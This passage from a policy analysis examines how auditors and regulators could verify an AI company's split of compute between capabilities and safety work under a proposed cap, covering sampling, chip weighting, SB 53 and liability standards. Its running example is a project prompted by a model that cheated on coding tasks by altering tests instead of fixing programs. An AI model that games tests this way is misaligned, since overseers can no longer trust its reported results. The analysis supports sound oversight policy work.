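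The company then publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, its conversion ratios, an estimate of its error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If mislabelled projects used 10 per cent of the compute in that category, the sample would include at least one of them about 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9^30). If they used 2 per cent, the chance would be about 45 per cent. Even when the sample includes a mislabelled project, the error is exposed only if the company describes the project honestly and a reader recognises what it is.

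Finally, an outside auditor verifies the report. Dean and Larsen argue that, with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if the company had strong reasons to cheat. They consider their basic version too weak to verify a slowdown. No company appears to have adopted the scheme, so the 6 per cent is a projection. A law that used the figure would also have to say what it is a percentage of. A company that reported a capabilities share of 14 per cent might have used 20 per cent if the error is measured against all compute, but less than 15 per cent if it is measured against the reported share.

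### From SB 53 to financial reports

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these reports through a channel that carries penalties for misreporting. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then moving as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation with "real liability". They expect that a chief executive who might be punished for a false report would order more internal checks.

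Under SB 53, a company's liability for a disputed label would depend heavily on the wording of its framework. The law's exception for honest and reasonable statements would protect most disputed labels, but it does not cover a failure to follow the framework. If the framework promised "an accurate allocation report every two weeks", an honest mistake about a label might break that promise and cost the company up to $1 million. A company could avoid this by promising only to report its honest classification. It could also amend the framework to remove the promise, because SB 53 does not require allocation reports.

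Compute figures may soon appear in some companies' financial disclosures. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Investors would have reason to care how compute is split between serving customers and research, since only serving customers brings in revenue now. Securities law would treat the same wrong figure differently depending on the document. The company would have almost no defense if the figure appeared in a registration statement, while most later fraud claims would require proof of fault.

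### An ambiguous tenth

An auditor can use simple arithmetic to check whether a company's log includes all its GPU-hours. If the company has 100,000 chips, its log for two weeks has to account for 100,000 × 336, or 33.6 million, GPU-hours, including idle ones. Omitting hours makes the total too small, but mislabeled hours still count toward it, so this check cannot detect them.

Labels for what compute was used for are also harder to define. Dean and Larsen say they cannot give a crisp definition of capabilities work and that there are many edge cases. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and thinks a regulator would struggle to separate them because the company knows far more about the work. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is a well-known example. *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* discusses the worry that it could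 advance capabilities more than alignment (making models act as people intend).

Suppose a law caps capabilities work at 15 per cent of a company's compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026, blog version) estimates that a cap at this level from January 2027 would delay a rapid, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress by about a year. The company with 100,000 chips uses them as follows over two weeks.

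| Use of compute | GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 18.48 million | 55 per cent |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 3.02 million | 9 per cent |
| Research that is clearly about safety | 3.02 million | 9 per cent |
| Research that is clearly about capabilities | 3.36 million | 10 per cent |
| A project on cheating in coding tasks | 3.36 million | 10 per cent |
| Idle | 2.35 million | 7 per cent |

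The project began because the company's model sometimes cheated on coding tasks, for instance by altering the tests instead of fixing the program. The team built thousands of new tasks, trained copies of the model on them, and found a method that makes the model cheat less and write better code.

The company can count every hour correctly and still arrive at three different figures for its capabilities share, depending on how it classifies the project. If the project is safety research, the share is 10 per cent, within the cap. If it is capabilities research, the share is 20 per cent, a third above the cap. Splitting the hours evenly between the two puts the share exactly at the 15 per cent cap, which the company would be glad to accept.

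If a rule classified research by its purpose, the regulator would have to look for evidence of that purpose in the company's proposals and emails. These might not settle the question, because people can want the same project for different reasons. The researchers may have wanted to stop the cheating, while the manager who approved most of the chips wanted a better coding product. A company could also learn to label every proposal as safety research, whatever its purpose.

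### Classifying work by its effect

Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety, so the regulator does not need to know what anyone intended. The cheating project made the model better at coding, so all its hours count toward the cap, and the company has exceeded it.

However, effects can take time to appear, so a company that reports every two weeks may have to classify an experiment months before anyone knows whether it was useful. Effects can also be hard to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's public risk report understated how much its progress had accelerated. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said of AI's contribution that "it's hard to say exactly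 how much". If the company struggles to measure this effect across all its research, an auditor will probably struggle too when measuring it for a single project.

Counting any positive effect could also reduce safety research. To get back under the cap, the company in the example has to cut 5 per cent of its compute from either the cheating project or its ordinary capabilities research. It will probably cut the cheating project, because the other work makes better products. Dean and Larsen seem willing to tolerate small effects, since they say the exact definition matters little if work outside the capabilities category cannot produce large gains. A law would have to choose between that test and "any positive effect".

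The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests a way to deal with small effects. Auditors would confirm that a project was safety research and then estimate how much the company would gain by using the project's discoveries in its best models. The regulator would adjust the required amount of safety research based on those gains. In modelling one version of its plan, the group assumes that safety research using 25 per cent of a company's compute advances capabilities as much as using another 5 per cent directly on them. If an auditor applied that ratio to the cheating project, a fifth of its hours would count, and the company's capabilities share would be 12 per cent. But the ratio is an assumption, and the share would exceed 15 per cent if more than half the hours counted.

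A regulator could also measure the combined effect of all a company's work. *AI #197*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a measure for pacing. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a fall means that the model has improved. Calculating it doesn't require anyone to label research. But it can't identify which project caused an improvement, and it would miss gains from the later training stages, which a base model has not yet gone through. It would work better as a warning that gives auditors a reason to examine a company's labels if perplexity falls unusually fast while the company reports little capabilities research.

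### Publishing the work

One of four options in the AI Futures Project's August article would make it matter less how a company labels its compute. Companies would have to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for "transparent" safety research, whose code and results they publish, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else. A company would have little reason to do capabilities research in the transparent part, because it would pay for all the compute but share the benefits with its competitors. The group thinks a limit on risk, judged by outside assessors, would be better if done well, but harder to carry out.

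Under this plan, an auditor mostly has to check that the company published the work, which is much easier than deciding what the work was for. The company in the example could count the hours from its cheating project as transparent research if it had published its new tasks and training method, but not if it had kept them secret.

A company that has to publish the code from its safety experiments may not want to use its best code in them, and experiments with worse code may teach researchers less about the models that people use. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's architecture, and would let researchers ask auditors for others. It would start with a requirement of 5 per cent, which it considers small enough to be acceptable even if companies used all of it on capabilities, and would raise the requirement if the arrangement worked.

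Companies may also resist disclosure. Anthropic regards information about its compute and training as commercially sensitive, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). McCandlish added that revealing what is speeding up the company's research could give others a road map for going faster. His objection is self-interested, but it applies directly to the cheating project. Publishing the method would help every competitor train a better coding model, which is the kind of progress the cap is meant to slow.

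Secrecy is less of an obstacle to reporting how compute was divided among uses. Lifland thinks public disclosure is desirable but not strictly necessary if outside auditors verify the allocation. A confidential report would give the regulator the figures it needs to enforce a cap, but outsiders would have less chance to challenge a doubtful label for what the compute was used for.

### Strict liability for hours, bad faith for labels

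A third approach is to apply different standards to the hours and the labels in a report. The company would be strictly liable for leaving out hours or recording them wrongly, but liable for a wrong label only if it acted in bad faith, meaning that it did not believe the label was correct. Because the company controls its logs and can check them against the number of chips, strict liability for hours would seldom punish it for errors it could not have prevented. Strict liability for labels would often punish it for failing to predict which side of an argument the regulator would take.

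Even when reporting hours, the company should not choose how to weight different types of chip. Suppose it has 90,000 older chips serving customers and 6,000 newer ones doing capabilities research, all in constant use. If each newer chip counts as two older ones, the research share is 12,000 ÷ 102,000, or about 12 per cent. If each counts as three, the share is 18,000 ÷ 108,000, or about 17 per cent, which exceeds the cap. The law should therefore apply strict liability to the raw hours reported for each type of chip and have the regulator set the conversion ratios.

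In the cheating project example, the company would owe nothing if its reviewers sincerely considered the project safety research. It would be liable if its managers tracked the project internally as an effort to improve coding scores but reported it as safety work. Even if the company owed nothing, the regulator could decide that similar projects count as capabilities research from then on.

Bad faith would be hard to prove with the access outside evaluators now have. Anthropic gives six METR researchers roughly the access of an employee, but Infobae reports that this excludes attorney–client privileged communications and details of model architecture. The researchers might therefore not see a company lawyer's advice on how to label a project, or the technical details that show what the project achieved.

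According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the evaluator Apollo Research, one of four groups that signed agreements with OpenAI in November, cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction matters because conversations are a natural way to learn why a team did an experiment. The agreement was not designed for auditing compute allocation, and a regulator with the power to demand documents could learn more. The AI Futures Project even suggests that whistleblower interviews might be enough to verify an allocation if the penalties were harsh.

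Even if better monitoring technology could identify a job as training, it would not show whether the training was for safety or capabilities.

A bad-faith standard would not catch an optimistic company that sincerely puts every mixed project in the category that suits it, which is safety under a cap on capabilities work or a minimum for safety research. A legislature could limit this by requiring a separate line for mixed work. The company in the example would report 10 per cent for clear capabilities research and 10 per cent for mixed research, with a short description of the cheating project. The regulator could then decide how much of the mixed work to count against the cap. A company that left a project out of the mixed line could be liable unless it produced written reasons from before the report was due. Presumptive liability would then apply to the one labelling decision that the company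 can document in advance.
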